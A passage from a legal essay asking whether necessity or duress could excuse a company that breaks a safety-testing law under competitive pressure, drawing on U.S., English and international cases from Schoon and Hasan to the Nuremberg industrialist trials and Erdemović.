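Passengers need to throw things into the river only until the storm ends, but homelessness continues, so a defence based on it would apply every day to everyone in the same position and would in effect change who may use empty houses. On this reasoning, economic need usually fails the imminence requirement. It fails almost as often on the requirement that there be no lawful alternative, because the defendant can normally apply for public help. Both objections apply even if poverty is a serious harm.

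Schwartz explains the cabin example in economic terms. A hiker caught in a snowstorm cannot negotiate with an absent owner, so the law allows what they would probably have agreed to. In Anacortes, the shop's manager was present and plainly did not agree. This explanation fits the cases fairly well, but it is a less satisfying reason to convict people who had no money to bargain with.

### A company that expects to fail

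American law does not entirely exclude financial harm as a basis for necessity. In *Bailey*, the prison-escape case, the U.S. Supreme Court gave the example of someone who destroys a dike to save more valuable property from a flood. *Schoon* cites an 1810 case about a ship that broke an embargo because bad weather had made it necessary to sell the cargo at a foreign port. In both examples, natural forces caused the threatened loss. Courts no longer require a natural cause, but no comparable line of cases extends the defense to a business under pressure from competitors.

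The battery company will say that eight weeks of testing would have bankrupted it. A prosecutor can reply that it could lawfully have borrowed money, asked the regulator for an exemption, sold the business or closed. Under *Bailey*, necessity fails if the defendant had a reasonable chance to obey the law and also avoid the harm. The company can fairly object to the last option, because closing is the harm it wanted to avoid. If no lender or buyer existed and the regulator had refused an exemption, the lack of a lawful alternative would be a real issue for the jury.

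The comparison of harms is a bigger problem for the company. Section 3.02(1)(a) weighs the harm avoided against the harm the broken law is meant to prevent, which for a testing rule is burns and deaths. The company can point only to financial losses, much of which will be gains for its rivals. Courts have rejected the necessity defense even for hungry people, whose need could outweigh a shopkeeper's loss.

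The legislature's choice further weakens the company's position. In *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001), a non-profit supplied marijuana to patients whose doctors had approved it. California allowed this, but federal law did not. A lower court thought that medical necessity could be a defence. The Supreme Court reversed because Congress had made an exception only for government-approved research. Justice Thomas wrote that no version of the necessity defence can succeed when the legislature has already made a "determination of values".

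A legislature that requires safety tests normally knows that they take time and money, and that some companies can't afford them. Bankruptcy law also deals with businesses that can't pay their debts. A court could therefore say that lawmakers had already weighed the company's problem. That argument would be less convincing if the rule was very old and nobody had imagined the product when it was written.

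The surrender requirement in *Bailey* also limits how long the defence can last. For a company, the equivalent would be to resume testing once the emergency was over. But competition continues from season to season, so a company that could plead it would be almost permanently exempt from the testing rule. German industrialists who pleaded necessity after the Second World War said that their own government had threatened them, whereas a company pleading only competition alleges no such threat.

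### A company that says it prevented a disaster

The worse-replacement argument avoids several of these objections because it weighs injuries against injuries. Suppose the rival's packs would have caused ten fires over the season. The company took the rival's customers by shipping early, and its own untested packs caused four fires. The company says it prevented six.

The calculation leaves out what the company could have done lawfully. If warning the regulator would have led to a recall after two fires, the company could have prevented the other eight without committing a crime. The company also assumes that every customer who bought its pack would otherwise have bought the rival's. If half of them would have kept their old packs, which were safe, the rival would have caused only five extra fires, and shipping early would have prevented just one. A court would probably find that the link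 between the crime and the benefit was too indirect and that the fires were not imminent when the company shipped.

*Schoon* shows how strictly courts can apply these conditions even to people with no financial interest. In December 1989, about thirty protesters entered a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, splashed fake blood on the counters and walls, and refused to leave. They wanted to end American involvement in El Salvador. The trial judge found that their motives were purely humanitarian but would not let them argue necessity.

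The Ninth Circuit agreed and went further than it needed to, holding that necessity is never available for indirect civil disobedience, meaning a protest that breaks one law in order to change a different law or policy. Blocking a tax office would not stop killings in El Salvador unless Congress changed its policy. The court also treated lobbying Congress as a lawful alternative, however unlikely it was to succeed. Judge Fernandez agreed with the result but thought earlier decisions did not allow a blanket rule.

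Protesters have since pleaded necessity over actions against an AI company, but the court's reasoning is also somewhat relevant to the companies themselves. A company that breaks a safety law to show that the law is misguided, or to push the government into regulating its rivals, is in much the same position as the protesters, unlike a company trying to stop a particular fire. The court said that if a city ordered officials to put a suspected carcinogen in the drinking water, people who physically blocked the delivery would be preventing a concrete harm. It also said that a lawful alternative must be reasonable, so a prisoner need not wait in a burning cell for a possible rescue.

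A company could therefore have a good defence in some emergencies. Suppose a flood cuts off a hospital, its generators fail, and the battery company is the only business near enough to supply power for the ventilators. The company sends twenty uncertified packs that night, tells the staff about the missing tests and takes the packs back when the power returns. The deaths are imminent, the packs directly prevent them, and no lawful supplier can arrive in time. Making money from the sale would not necessarily defeat the defence, although a jury might look harder at the company's motives.

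Even here, the company could lose the defense under § 3.02(1)(b) if the testing law had its own procedure for emergency approval. The company would have to use that procedure unless it was impossible to do so in time. And if a pack exploded and killed a patient, older law would be much stricter than the Code. Lyons (2013) contrasts the traditional rule, which forbids taking innocent lives even to save others, with the Code, which permits it in some circumstances.

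Uncertainty makes the more ambitious necessity claims difficult. The Hawaii Legislature's *Commentary on §703-302* says that if the law does not admit necessity where "disastrous consequences" are highly probable, it can never admit it. The hospital easily meets that standard, but a company that breaks a safety law today because a rival might cause a catastrophe in three years does not. Describing a bigger catastrophe isn't enough, because although a small probability of enormous harm may amount to a large expected loss, the defence also requires imminence and a direct link.

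### Whether the defence is too narrow

Some scholars want juries to hear these arguments much more often. Schwartz cites Shaun Martin (2005), who sees necessity as a radical defence that challenges the foundations of American capitalism and democracy, and William Quigley (2003), who wants jurors in civil disobedience cases to have more room to consider social justice. *Schoon* mentions critics who accuse judges of raising the usual low threshold for putting a defence to the jury to keep necessity out.

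Schwartz replies that this is a minority view and has had no success in federal courts. He thinks necessity is useful because legislatures cannot list every exception in advance. But it also replaces a fixed rule with a judgment about which evil was worse, and different courts will judge differently. He would allow it for federal crimes that come from the common law, such as theft, and refuse it for regulatory offences unless the statute provides for it. A company that sold untested products in breach of a federal safety regulation would then have no necessity defence, even in the hospital case, unless Congress had written one.

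That seems too strict for the hospital, and the Supreme Court has not adopted it. In *Oakland Cannabis* the majority called it an open question whether federal courts can ever recognise a necessity defence that no statute provides. Justice Stevens and two colleagues objected that earlier decisions had never doubted that courts could. They also thought the Court should have left open whether a seriously ill patient, rather than a distributor, could use the defence when nothing else would prevent starvation or extraordinary suffering.

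The critics' complaint about *Moe* is reasonable, because the jury never heard the evidence of poverty and might have found it relevant. But a wider defence would also be open to large manufacturers. They could hire economists to estimate how many fires their rivals would have caused, while the marchers in Anacortes went to trial without a lawyer.

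## Duress and why commercial pressure is not a threat of the right kind

If the battery company cannot show that shipping early prevented a greater evil, it might plead duress, arguing that it gave in to pressure nobody could have withstood. Courts usually treat duress as an excuse, so the company would not have to argue that skipping the tests was right. But duress requires a threat, and the rival has only announced a launch date.

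### What counts as duress

Finkelstein, in *Duress*, lists the requirements that American courts generally accept:

- Someone threatened death or serious injury, to the defendant or often to a relative.
- Carrying out the threat would have been illegal.
- The harm was imminent.
- The defendant had no reasonable chance to escape, for example by going to the police.
- The defendant had not voluntarily entered a situation in which coercion was likely, as people do when they join a violent gang.

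Two more requirements are less settled. The crime must not be murder, and the person making the threat must have ordered that particular crime. A taxi driver meets all seven requirements if an armed passenger demands a ride to a bank and then robs it.

The rival's launch meets hardly any of the requirements for duress. The rival has not threatened to hurt anyone or demanded anything. The gunman in the taxi wants the driver to obey, whereas the rival would probably prefer that the company finish its tests and miss the season.

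As quoted in the encyclopedia article *Excuse*, section 2.09(1) of the Model Penal Code allows a duress defense for someone who gave in to illegal violence, or a threat of it, against themselves or anybody else, if "a person of reasonable firmness" facing the same pressure could not have held out. This is wider than the traditional rule. According to the treatise section *§ 23.08. Model Penal Code* on vLex, the threat need not be deadly or imminent, and earlier beatings can be enough. Some legislatures have adopted narrower rules. The New York State Senate's *Section 40.00 Duress*, for example, covers a threat only if it is of "imminent use of unlawful physical force".

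Companies have a better argument from the defence's rationale than from its wording. The Code's drafters thought the law would be "hypocritical" if it demanded a standard that judges could not say they themselves should and could meet. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-231*, which explains a statute closely based on the Code, says that the criminal law should not condemn what most people would do in similar circumstances. The battery company could use this reasoning and call ten other manufacturers to testify that they would have shipped too.

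Even if the jury believed all ten, that would show that the pressure was hard to resist, but § 2.09 also requires the pressure to come from unlawful force. Jurors can also expect more firmness than an industry usually shows, much as Hand expected more care than most tug owners took. Guidance from Australia's Attorney-General's Department, on a federal code with a somewhat different test, says that people must sometimes endure the threatened harm rather than commit the offence. If that is true of people facing violence, a company can hardly claim that it never has to endure a bad season.

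In duress cases, English juries decide whether the defendant reasonably believed there was good cause to fear death or serious injury, and whether a sober person of reasonable firmness, with the defendant's characteristics, would have responded in the same way. The Crown Prosecution Service takes this test from *R v Graham* (1981). Age, sex, pregnancy, serious disability and recognised mental illness may be relevant, but ordinary susceptibility to pressure is not. A company's thin profit margins seem even less likely to count.

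In *Regina Respondent and Howe Appellant* (1987), usually called *R v Howe*, the House of Lords confirmed that the test for duress is objective and held that duress is no defence to murder, whether the defendant did the killing or helped. Lord Hailsham reasoned that an innocent person's life is at least as valuable as the defendant's own. Manufacturers rarely face murder charges, but this reasoning makes it difficult to argue that fear for a company's finances should excuse endangering a stranger's life.

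### Threats to property, reputation and livelihood

Courts have long refused to accept economic threats as duress. Alexander MacGrowther fought in the Jacobite rebellion of 1745 and said that he had joined because the Duke of Perth threatened to burn the houses and drive off the cattle of men who refused. In *MacGrowther's Case* (1746), the court replied that the only excuse was force against the person and a present fear of death. The Duke's threat to MacGrowther's livelihood was plainly illegal, and the Duke could carry it out, so MacGrowther had a better case than a company that has only lost customers.

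Modern courts generally exclude loss of reputation and psychological distress too. In England, according to the Crown Prosecution Service, even a threat of serious psychological injury is not enough. But a defendant under several kinds of pressure may still have a defence. In *R v Valderrama-Vega* (1985), a man accused of smuggling cocaine said he was in financial trouble and that a criminal gang had threatened to kill his family and expose his homosexuality. The Court of Appeal thought the defence could apply if he would not have acted without the death threats, even though the other pressures also influenced him.

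Wayne LaFave and Austin Scott, whose treatise Finkelstein quotes, think it is wrong in principle to require a threat of death or serious injury, and would accept some threats to property or reputation. They have a point about minor crimes. Suppose an arsonist threatens to burn down a shop while it is empty unless the owner signs a false delivery note. Many honest people would sign. Under § 2.09 the owner has no excuse, because the arsonist has threatened only a building.

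The Code avoids much of this harshness by also allowing the owner to plead choice of evils, since losing a shop is worse than a false delivery note. If the arsonist instead demands that the owner sell heaters likely to electrocute customers, choice of evils fails too, and the threat can at most reduce the owner's sentence.

LaFave and Scott's wider rule would not obviously help the battery company. They had in mind threats to *destroy* property, and a company doesn't own its customers. In *Mogul Steamship v McGregor, Gow* (1892), a group of shipping lines cut their freight rates so far that a competitor in the China tea trade could not make a profit. The House of Lords held that the competitor had no claim, because the lines had used no unlawful means. If the battery company's rival breaks the testing law, its competition may be unlawful, and the company can report it. But the company still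 has not faced force against a person.

The company might instead blame its lenders, who do make demands. *R v Cole* (1994) suggests that a duress defence would still fail. A loan shark had threatened a man and his girlfriend with serious violence unless the man repaid a debt, so he robbed several building societies to get the money. The Crown Prosecution Service explains that duress was not available because the loan shark had never told him to commit a crime. A bank demanding repayment also leaves the borrower to decide how to find the money, and it threatens a lawsuit rather than violence.

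A board that tells an executive to "ship on Friday or resign" has given an order, but it threatens only the executive's job. Dismissing an executive is normally lawful, and at worst a breach of contract.

### Choosing to compete

Even a genuine threat of violence may not excuse defendants who put themselves at risk of it. The burglar in *R v Hasan* had worked as a driver and minder for Claire Taeger, who ran an escort agency. The House of Lords recounts his claim that Taeger's boyfriend, Frank Sullivan, had boasted to him of several killings and threatened his family. The Court of Appeal had quashed Hasan's conviction because the trial judge asked only whether he knew he was likely to face threats, not whether he had foreseen pressure to commit crimes of the type he committed.

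The House of Lords restored the conviction in 2005. Lord Bingham held that people who become or remain associated with criminals lose the defence if they know, or ought to know, that they may face compulsion, even if they do not foresee what they will be made to do. Baroness Hale would have required them to foresee pressure to commit crimes of some sort. She was concerned about people, such as battered wives, who have other reasons for associating with a violent person and then find it hard to leave.

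Section 2.09(2) of the Model Penal Code has a similar bar, which the Hawaii State Legislature's *§702-231 Duress* follows closely. Defendants lose the defence if they recklessly put themselves in a situation where duress was probable. If they did so negligently, they lose it only for offences that require no more than negligence.

This is stricter than the Code's rule on necessity. The farmer who recklessly starts a fire can still plead necessity for purposely burning a neighbour's field, but someone who recklessly joins a gang and then purposely burns the same field under threat cannot plead duress.

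A court would not normally reach this question with the battery company, because the company faced no threat that could excuse it. But suppose a court did accept commercial pressure as a kind of duress. If the founders had started the company knowing that three rivals were shipping untested packs, and had raised money by promising investors that they would be first to market, they would have known they were putting themselves in a position where pressure to cut corners was probable.

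An older company could say that it had made battery packs for twenty years before the first careless rival appeared. This might not help under Lord Bingham's rule, since people can lose the defence by remaining in a dangerous association as well as by joining one, and the company chooses each year whether to stay in the business.

The comparison with gangs is weak because the judges in *Hasan* wanted to discourage people from associating with criminals, while governments generally want companies to enter markets and compete. If entering a market counted as fault, a newcomer that intended to test everything properly would be treated like one that expected to cut corners from the start. It seems fairer to look at what the company did to increase the pressure. Promising shops a delivery date that left no time for testing is closer to joining a gang than merely selling battery packs is. A company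 that foresaw the pressure could also have budgeted for the eight weeks.

### The price of business and the dynamited oil rig

A federal court in New York had to distinguish commercial pressure from violent threats in a bribery case. In the mid-1990s, Azerbaijan was selling off state companies, and its president could decide whether and when to sell the state oil company, SOCAR. Prosecutors said that Frederic Bourke and others had paid officials to encourage the sale and let the group take part in it. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) forbids bribing foreign officials to win business, but allows payments that are lawful under the foreign country's written law. Bourke argued that the officials had extorted the money and that Azerbaijani law therefore relieved him of responsibility.

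Judge Scheindlin (2008), in *United States of America against Viktor Kozeny*, replied that this relief excused the payer without making the payment lawful. She added that extortion under the American statute would cover a payment to keep an oil rig "from being dynamited", but not one that an official demands as the price of entering a market or winning a contract, because the payer then makes a "conscious decision" to pay. She said that the payer seeking business, unlike the one protecting the rig, could have turned his back and walked away.

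Scheindlin used the oil-rig example to discuss whether someone who pays to save a rig has the "corrupt" intent that the FCPA requires. She dealt with duress separately, in a footnote, where she repeated that it requires a threat of death or serious injury, so the example does not extend duress to threats against property. A company accused of selling untested products could rely on the example only if its offence also required a corrupt motive.

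Walking away is also easier for some companies than others. An investor who has not yet bought anything in Azerbaijan loses only an opportunity, while a company that has already spent $500 million on wells there might lose most of that money if it leaves when an official threatens to cancel its licence. Scheindlin's two examples do not settle the second case, although a threat to cancel a licence seems closer to the price of doing business than to dynamite.

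In *United States v. Kozeny*, Judge Scheindlin offered to instruct the jury on "true extortion" if Bourke produced evidence of it. After a five-week trial, the jury convicted him of conspiring to violate the FCPA and of making false statements. Scheindlin (2009) refused to acquit him or order a new trial.

The banana company Chiquita paid millions of dollars to the AUC, an armed Colombian paramilitary group, and said it had done so under duress to protect its operations. In June 2024, a federal jury in Florida held Chiquita liable for killings by the group between 1997 and 2004 and awarded about $38.3 million to the families of eight men (Michigan Public, 2024). The company said it would appeal.

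The company's former general manager in Colombia told the jury how voluntary payments to an earlier armed group became payments to the AUC, according to the National Security Archive (2024). This was a civil case under Colombian law on negligence and hazardous activity, as the families' lawyers at Cohen Milstein explain, so the jury did not decide when duress excuses a crime. But a company that pays gunmen for years to keep its farms open has a weaker claim of duress than a manager who pays once to save a worker's life.

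### Why a contract is easier to undo

Since the 1970s, English courts have accepted that a party may escape a contract made under economic duress, which covers certain kinds of financial pressure. A company might reasonably wonder why the same pressure cannot excuse a crime.

Hodge and Burrows (2021), in *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd*, agreed on three requirements for duress in contract. The other party's threat or pressure must have been illegitimate, it must have caused the victim to make the contract, and the victim must have had no reasonable alternative. The victim need not have feared death or injury. The remedy is rescission, which means the court sets the contract aside.

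Times Travel, a travel agent in Birmingham, sold almost nothing except tickets to Pakistan on Pakistan International Airlines, the only airline flying there directly from Britain. The two disagreed about unpaid commission. In September 2012 the airline gave notice that it would end their contract, and cut the agent's fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60. It would restore the allocation only if the agent accepted a new contract and gave up its claims for past commission. Times Travel signed because it would otherwise have gone out of business.

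The airline accepted that Times Travel had no reasonable alternative, but the agent still lost in the UK Supreme Court. The airline had been entitled to cut the agent's tickets and end the contract. Lord Hodge, with three other judges agreeing, said that English law has no general rule against using superior bargaining power, and even a monopolist may drive a hard bargain. Lawful pressure becomes illegitimate only in rare cases, when the stronger party behaves reprehensibly. Lord Burrows would have found duress more readily if the stronger party had deliberately increased the other's vulnerability and made a demand it did not believe in. But the airline had genuinely believed that it did not owe the disputed commission.

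The claimants in *The Cenk K* (2012) had a better case. A shipowner broke its contract to carry their scrap metal to China and assured them it would find another ship and pay for their losses. When it was too late for them to make other arrangements, it offered a ship at a discount too small to cover those losses, and only if they gave up all claims over the replacement and its late arrival. The arbitrators released them from that agreement, and the High Court upheld the decision.

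If the battery company had signed away its patents under similar pressure, it might be able to rescind the contract and get them back. That would take an advantage away from the party that had applied the pressure. If a criminal court excused the company for selling untested packs, it would take nothing from the rival, and the tenant, who had threatened nobody, would lose the protection of the testing law. Rescission also puts the parties roughly back where they started, and a court cannot do that for someone who has been burned.

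The two areas of law also have different purposes. Pressure can undermine the reason for enforcing a contract, because a contract depends on consent, but a testing law applies whether or not the manufacturer agrees to it.

Contract law itself limits the excuse of duress when an innocent party would bear the loss. Under § 175 of the American Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a person who signs because an outsider threatened them can cancel the contract unless the other party acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the threat, and either gave something of value or relied on the deal. So if a gangster forces a shopkeeper to borrow from an unsuspecting bank, the shopkeeper must still repay the loan.

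## War-crimes trials and the plea that refusal would have changed nothing

A company that has only lost customers cannot plead duress, because nobody has threatened to hurt anyone. The German industrialists and officials tried after the Second World War had a better claim to duress, because they had lived under a government that imprisoned and killed people for disobedience. Some defendants in war-crimes trials also argued that their refusal would have changed nothing or made things worse.

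The main trial of Nazi leaders at Nuremberg ended in 1946. American judges then held twelve more trials there, in courts that the official record calls the Nuernberg Military Tribunals. They applied Control Council Law No. 10, which the four occupying powers had enacted. Under this law, a government's order did not free a defendant from responsibility, but it could reduce the sentence. The law did not mention threats, so the judges had to decide when a threat excused a crime. They usually called this defence necessity, although most lawyers would now call it duress.

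### Forced labour at Flick, Farben and Krupp

Friedrich Flick controlled a group of coal and steel companies, I.G. Farben made chemicals, and Krupp made steel and weapons. During the war all three used foreign civilians, prisoners of war and concentration-camp inmates as forced labour. Their managers said the government had left them no choice.

Farben's directors claimed they had acted under compulsion. The Nuernberg Military Tribunal that tried them described how government agencies set production quotas and a labour office decided which workers each company could hire or dismiss. Penalties for breaking the labour rules included concentration camps and death. The tribunal in the Krupp case recorded much the same argument from that company's directors, who said they could not have met the quotas without forced labour because there were too few other workers.

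Flick and five associates were the first of these industrialists to receive a verdict, in December 1947. The judges accepted necessity for four of them on the forced-labour charge, because the secret police were always ready to punish anyone who obstructed government regulations. They rejected it for Flick and for Bernhard Weiss, one of his managers. With Flick's approval, Weiss had sought a larger freight-car production quota for one of the group's plants and had helped to obtain Russian prisoners of war to do the work. According to the Nuernberg Military Tribunal in the Farben case, the judges found that the plant's management had started this plan to keep production near capacity, not out of fear.

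Weiss was still doing roughly what the government wanted. The judges in his case acknowledged that the war effort required companies to use all their facilities, and that the authorities punished both shortfalls and excess orders of materials. But nobody had threatened to punish Weiss for failing to ask for a bigger quota, and he lost the defence because his reason for asking was close to an ordinary business reason.

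The Nuernberg Military Tribunal followed this approach in the Farben case in 1948. The judges took their test, "whether moral choice was in fact possible", from the main Nuremberg trial. They excused the use of forced labour at most of Farben's plants because the company had given in to government pressure. The exception was Auschwitz, where Farben had built a plant and used inmates from the concentration camp. The majority found that the company had taken the initiative there, and convicted the five defendants most closely connected with the project.

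Judge Paul Hebert agreed with those five convictions but would have convicted all the members of Farben's managing board. According to the Nuernberg Military Tribunal record, he found in his separate opinion that Farben had largely set its own quotas, because its planners worked so closely with the government, and that it had often asked for forced workers. The directors might have preferred to employ Germans, but he did not think this preference was a defence.

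Hebert's point about quotas is strong against the directors who helped set them, because a person who asks for an order cannot very convincingly claim to have had no choice about obeying it. The point is less persuasive against a director who had no part in the planning, unless that director also welcomed the forced workers, as Hebert thought all the directors had.

The Krupp judges rejected the necessity defence altogether. According to extracts in *United States v. Alfried Krupp et al*, a teaching document from the International Committee of the Red Cross, they said the defence fails when the defendant's will "coincides" with the will of whoever is making the threats. They thought Krupp's directors had wanted what the government wanted. They also thought the worst likely penalty for refusing slave labour was that Alfried Krupp would lose his plant and the others their jobs.

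The Nuernberg Military Tribunal then assumed a worse outcome, that the directors would have been sent to a concentration camp. Even there, it reasoned, they would have been no worse off than the thousands of workers whom they exposed every day to starvation and air raids. It added that there were far more victims than defendants.

The judges compared the danger to the directors with everything the workers suffered, rather than with the suffering that a refusal would have prevented. If the directors had refused, the government might have appointed new managers and kept the workers in the same factories, in which case the refusal would have spared nobody. Courts do something similar in negligence cases when they ignore a wrong that a rival might have committed. The directors would probably have lost even if the judges had counted only the suffering a refusal would have prevented, because the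 judges did not believe that refusing would have put the directors' lives at risk.

The directors' account of their own conduct also hurt them. They said that fear of the Gestapo, the secret police, had forced them to obey, but also that they had defied it to help workers. For example, they said that they had supported a company doctor who did not want to comply with Gestapo orders to interfere with the pregnancies of women from eastern Europe. The judges thought that these claims contradicted each other. The directors' position has some merit, since quietly protecting a few people is much less dangerous than refusing to meet an armaments quota, but the example does suggest that they had more freedom than they admitted.

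Krupp's lawyers also argued that, even if no one had been threatened, Germany's economic emergency justified taking machinery from factories in occupied countries. The judges replied that the laws of war exist for emergencies, and that they would restrain no one if a country could ignore them whenever it thought its position was critical.

### Schlegelberger and the worse man

Franz Schlegelberger was a career civil servant who took charge of the German justice ministry when the minister died in January 1941. According to Lernen aus der Geschichte, a German website on teaching history, he left when Otto Thierack became minister on 20 August 1942. At the Justice trial in 1947, Schlegelberger said that Heinrich Himmler's police had been trying to take over the work of the courts, and that he had stayed because he feared a worse man would replace him.

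Schlegelberger was right about what would follow, and the Nuernberg Military Tribunal agreed that there was "much truth" in his prediction. In October 1942, less than two months after taking over, Thierack wrote that the courts could make only a small contribution to exterminating Jews, Poles, Russians and Gypsies, and that he intended to hand their cases to Himmler's SS. In extracts in Famous Trials' *United States of America v. Alstötter et al*, a former official states that the ministry assigned about 12,000 prisoners for transfer to the Gestapo.

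The tribunal largely accepted Schlegelberger's prediction that someone worse would have replaced him, but still convicted him of war crimes and crimes against humanity and sentenced him to life in prison. This makes his case the hardest test of the worse-replacement argument, because judges can usually reject the argument by doubting the prediction. The Land Court of Queensland did so when a mining company said that dirtier coal would replace its own.

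Franz Schlegelberger, who had run the German Ministry of Justice, argued at Nuremberg that a worse man would have replaced him if he had resigned. The judges answered that he had kept the ministry out of Himmler's hands by doing the regime's "dirty work" himself. He and his colleagues had used the courts to persecute Jews and Poles, terrorise people in occupied countries and destroy political opposition. The police later killed many more people, but the judges said this was little comfort to those who had survived the courts.

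One of Schlegelberger's victims was a Jewish man named Luftgas, whom a court had sentenced to two and a half years in prison for hoarding eggs. Hitler wanted him dead, and Schlegelberger signed the order that led to his execution. Schlegelberger also proposed that people with some Jewish ancestry choose between sterilisation and deportation, and later cited this as evidence that he had resisted sending them to concentration camps.

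Schlegelberger was on trial for the persecution he had helped to carry out, rather than for holding an office. The prospect of a worse successor bears on whether a minister should stay in office. If only the totals matter, a minister whose orders kill 1,000 people should stay when a successor's orders would have killed 10,000. But executing Luftgas did not directly protect anyone from the police. At most it kept Hitler satisfied with Schlegelberger for a little longer, and a defence that covered everything he did to keep his position would have had no obvious limit.

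The judges also suggested that Schlegelberger had helped to bring about the worse outcome. They reasoned that once courts had killed thousands of people, it was harder to object when the police killed tens of thousands. That seems plausible, but they did not show how much his conduct had affected the police. It is also hard to tell how much his departure mattered, because Hitler had publicly demanded the power to remove lenient judges in April 1942, four months before Schlegelberger left. The same demand for harsher courts may have caused both the change of minister and what happened afterwards.

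Schlegelberger could have refused to sign particular orders, though this would probably have ended his career. Famous Trials describes a county judge, Lothar Kreyssig, who issued injunctions to stop officials from sending hospital patients to their deaths. He refused to withdraw the injunctions and eventually resigned under pressure. Kreyssig did not stop the killings, but his case shows that an official could refuse and survive.

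Several defendants in the Justice trial weakened their position further by claiming to know nothing about the atrocities of the Gestapo and the concentration camps. The judges pointed out that the same defendants said they had stayed in office to keep Himmler out. To argue that a replacement would have been worse, they had to admit that they knew what Himmler was likely to do.

### Erdemović and victims who would have died anyway

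In July 1995, after Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica, a unit of their army shot hundreds of Muslim men and boys at Branjevo farm, near the village of Pilica. One of the soldiers, Dražen Erdemović, killed about 70 people. He said that he had refused at first, and that the others had told him to line up with the victims if he felt sorry for them. He pleaded guilty before the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia.

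Nobody disputed that Erdemović had caused those deaths. Whether others would have shot the same people mattered because duress usually requires the crime to be proportionate to the threat. If refusing would have saved 70 people, he had sacrificed them to save himself, but if the other soldiers would have shot them anyway, refusing would have saved no one and he would have died too.

In *Prosecutor v. Erdemović* (1997), the appeal judges held by three votes to two that duress is not a complete defence for a soldier who kills innocent people. It can only reduce the sentence. McDonald and Vohrah (1997), in *Joint Separate Opinion of Judge McDonald and Judge Vohrah*, gave the fullest explanation for the majority. They found no settled rule of international law on the question, so they looked at national laws:

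- Most civil-law countries, such as France and Belgium, allow duress as a defence to every crime, at least in their written codes.
- England and most other common-law countries exclude murder.
- Nearly all the systems they examined treat a person who acts under a threat to life as less blameworthy.

Only the last point amounted to a general principle, and the judges could not decide from it whether to acquit. They therefore considered what rule would best suit a court that tries war crimes. They quoted the English judge Lord Simon, who had worried that if duress were a defence to murder, a violent gang leader could give the whole gang immunity by threatening its members. They rejected an exception for victims who were certain to die, because they did not want the lawfulness of killing to depend on comparing lives.

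Antonio Cassese, the Italian judge who presided over the appeal, dissented. In *Separate and Dissenting Opinion of Judge Cassese* (1997), he argued that if there was no special rule for killing, the general rule on duress should apply. Besides the usual elements of duress, that rule requires that the crime not be disproportionate to the threat.

Cassese accepted that killing an innocent person would rarely, perhaps never, be proportionate if it saved only the killer. But he thought it could be proportionate if the victim would die whatever the accused did. He imagined a driver who unknowingly takes prisoners to their execution. To keep the driver quiet, the executioners order the driver to shoot one of the prisoners or be killed too. Cassese doubted that society could reasonably expect the driver to accept death when the prisoners would die anyway.

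He relied partly on Italian trials of men who had shot captured partisans. In one, a police captain named Bernardi refused to arrange the execution of three partisans until an official threatened to have him shot and the partisans killed as well. Italy's highest court overturned his conviction. In another, a court acquitted Masetti, the commander of a firing squad, and remarked that the two prisoners would have died even if he and his men had given up their lives.

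Cassese compared these cases with *Hölzer*, in which a Canadian court convicted three German soldiers of killing a wounded airman. The soldiers said an officer had forced them at gunpoint, but they did not claim that the airman would have died anyway. The court's legal adviser ruled out duress. Cassese concluded that courts were more willing to allow duress as a defence when refusal could not have saved the victims.

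Cassese's evidence for this pattern is mixed. Masetti's acquittal is the only one for which he quotes the court giving that reason. The German courts that acquitted some defendants applied a criminal code with no exception for killing, so they did not need that reason to acquit. Cassese also had serious doubts about whether the facts those courts accepted were true.

McDonald and Vohrah also describe a contrary Norwegian case. Three policemen had taken part in executing a man condemned by a Nazi court. The Norwegian court accepted that they would have died along with him if they had refused, but it did not excuse them from punishment on that ground.

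Cassese's best argument may be about notice. Yugoslav law, which Erdemović could be expected to know, allowed a defence of "extreme necessity" if the harm done did not exceed the harm threatened, and it made no exception for murder. Cassese thought it unfair to deny Erdemović a complete defence for policy reasons that judges borrowed mainly from English law after the event.

He wanted a new trial rather than a simple acquittal. The trial would decide whether Erdemović had known that his unit committed such crimes, whether the threat was real, and whether the others would have killed the victims without him. He warned that a court might find a defendant's prediction on that last question too speculative.

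The appeal judges sent the case back because a majority found that Erdemović had not understood the consequences of his plea. He pleaded guilty again, this time to a war crime, and in 1998 the tribunal sentenced him to five years in prison instead of the original ten.

### The Rome Statute and the continuing disagreement

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, did not adopt the majority's rule. Article 31(1)(d) excuses conduct caused by duress if:

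- the duress comes from a threat of imminent death, or of continuing or imminent serious bodily harm, to the defendant or someone else;
- the defendant acts "necessarily and reasonably" to avoid the threat;
- the defendant does not intend to cause a greater harm than the one to be avoided.

The threat may come from other people or from circumstances beyond the defendant's control, so the article covers much of what national laws call necessity. Because it does not exclude murder, a soldier who kills one person to stay alive might have a defence that the *Erdemović* majority would have refused.

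The article is less clear about a soldier who kills 70 people under the same threat. Seventy deaths are a greater harm than one, but if the victims would have died anyway, a defence lawyer could argue that obeying added no deaths and refusing would have added the soldier's own. The article does not specify whether judges should count all the deaths the defendant caused or only those a refusal would have prevented. Because the test depends on what the defendant intended, an honest mistake about the victims' fate might also matter, although the defendant still has to act reasonably.

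The International Criminal Court has not had to settle whether this plea can succeed. In 2021 it convicted Dominic Ongwen, a Lord's Resistance Army commander whom the group had abducted as a child in Uganda. The judges rejected duress because they found that he had not faced an imminent threat when he committed the crimes.

People who prefer Cassese's view often say that the majority's rule cannot deter anyone, since a soldier who expects to be killed within a minute if he refuses will give little thought to prison. Cassese also objected that a reduced sentence does not solve the problem, because a conviction still implies that the defendant should have acted differently, which here would have meant dying without saving anyone.

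The majority's supporters can reply that a firm rule might influence soldiers and commanders before they reach the execution site. They can add that refusal is sometimes less futile than it looks to one soldier. Each of ten soldiers may obey because the other nine would shoot anyway, even though the killing would stop if all ten refused.

Cassese describes a case in which refusal would have worked. In 1918 a German submarine commander, Helmut Patzig, torpedoed the hospital ship *Llandovery Castle* and then had his crew fire on the survivors to hide the sinking. Two of his officers stood trial in Leipzig in 1921. Their lawyers suggested that Patzig would have enforced his orders at gunpoint. The court replied that if his subordinates had refused, he would have had to give up, because he could not have hidden the sinking without their help.

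### How much carries over to ordinary business

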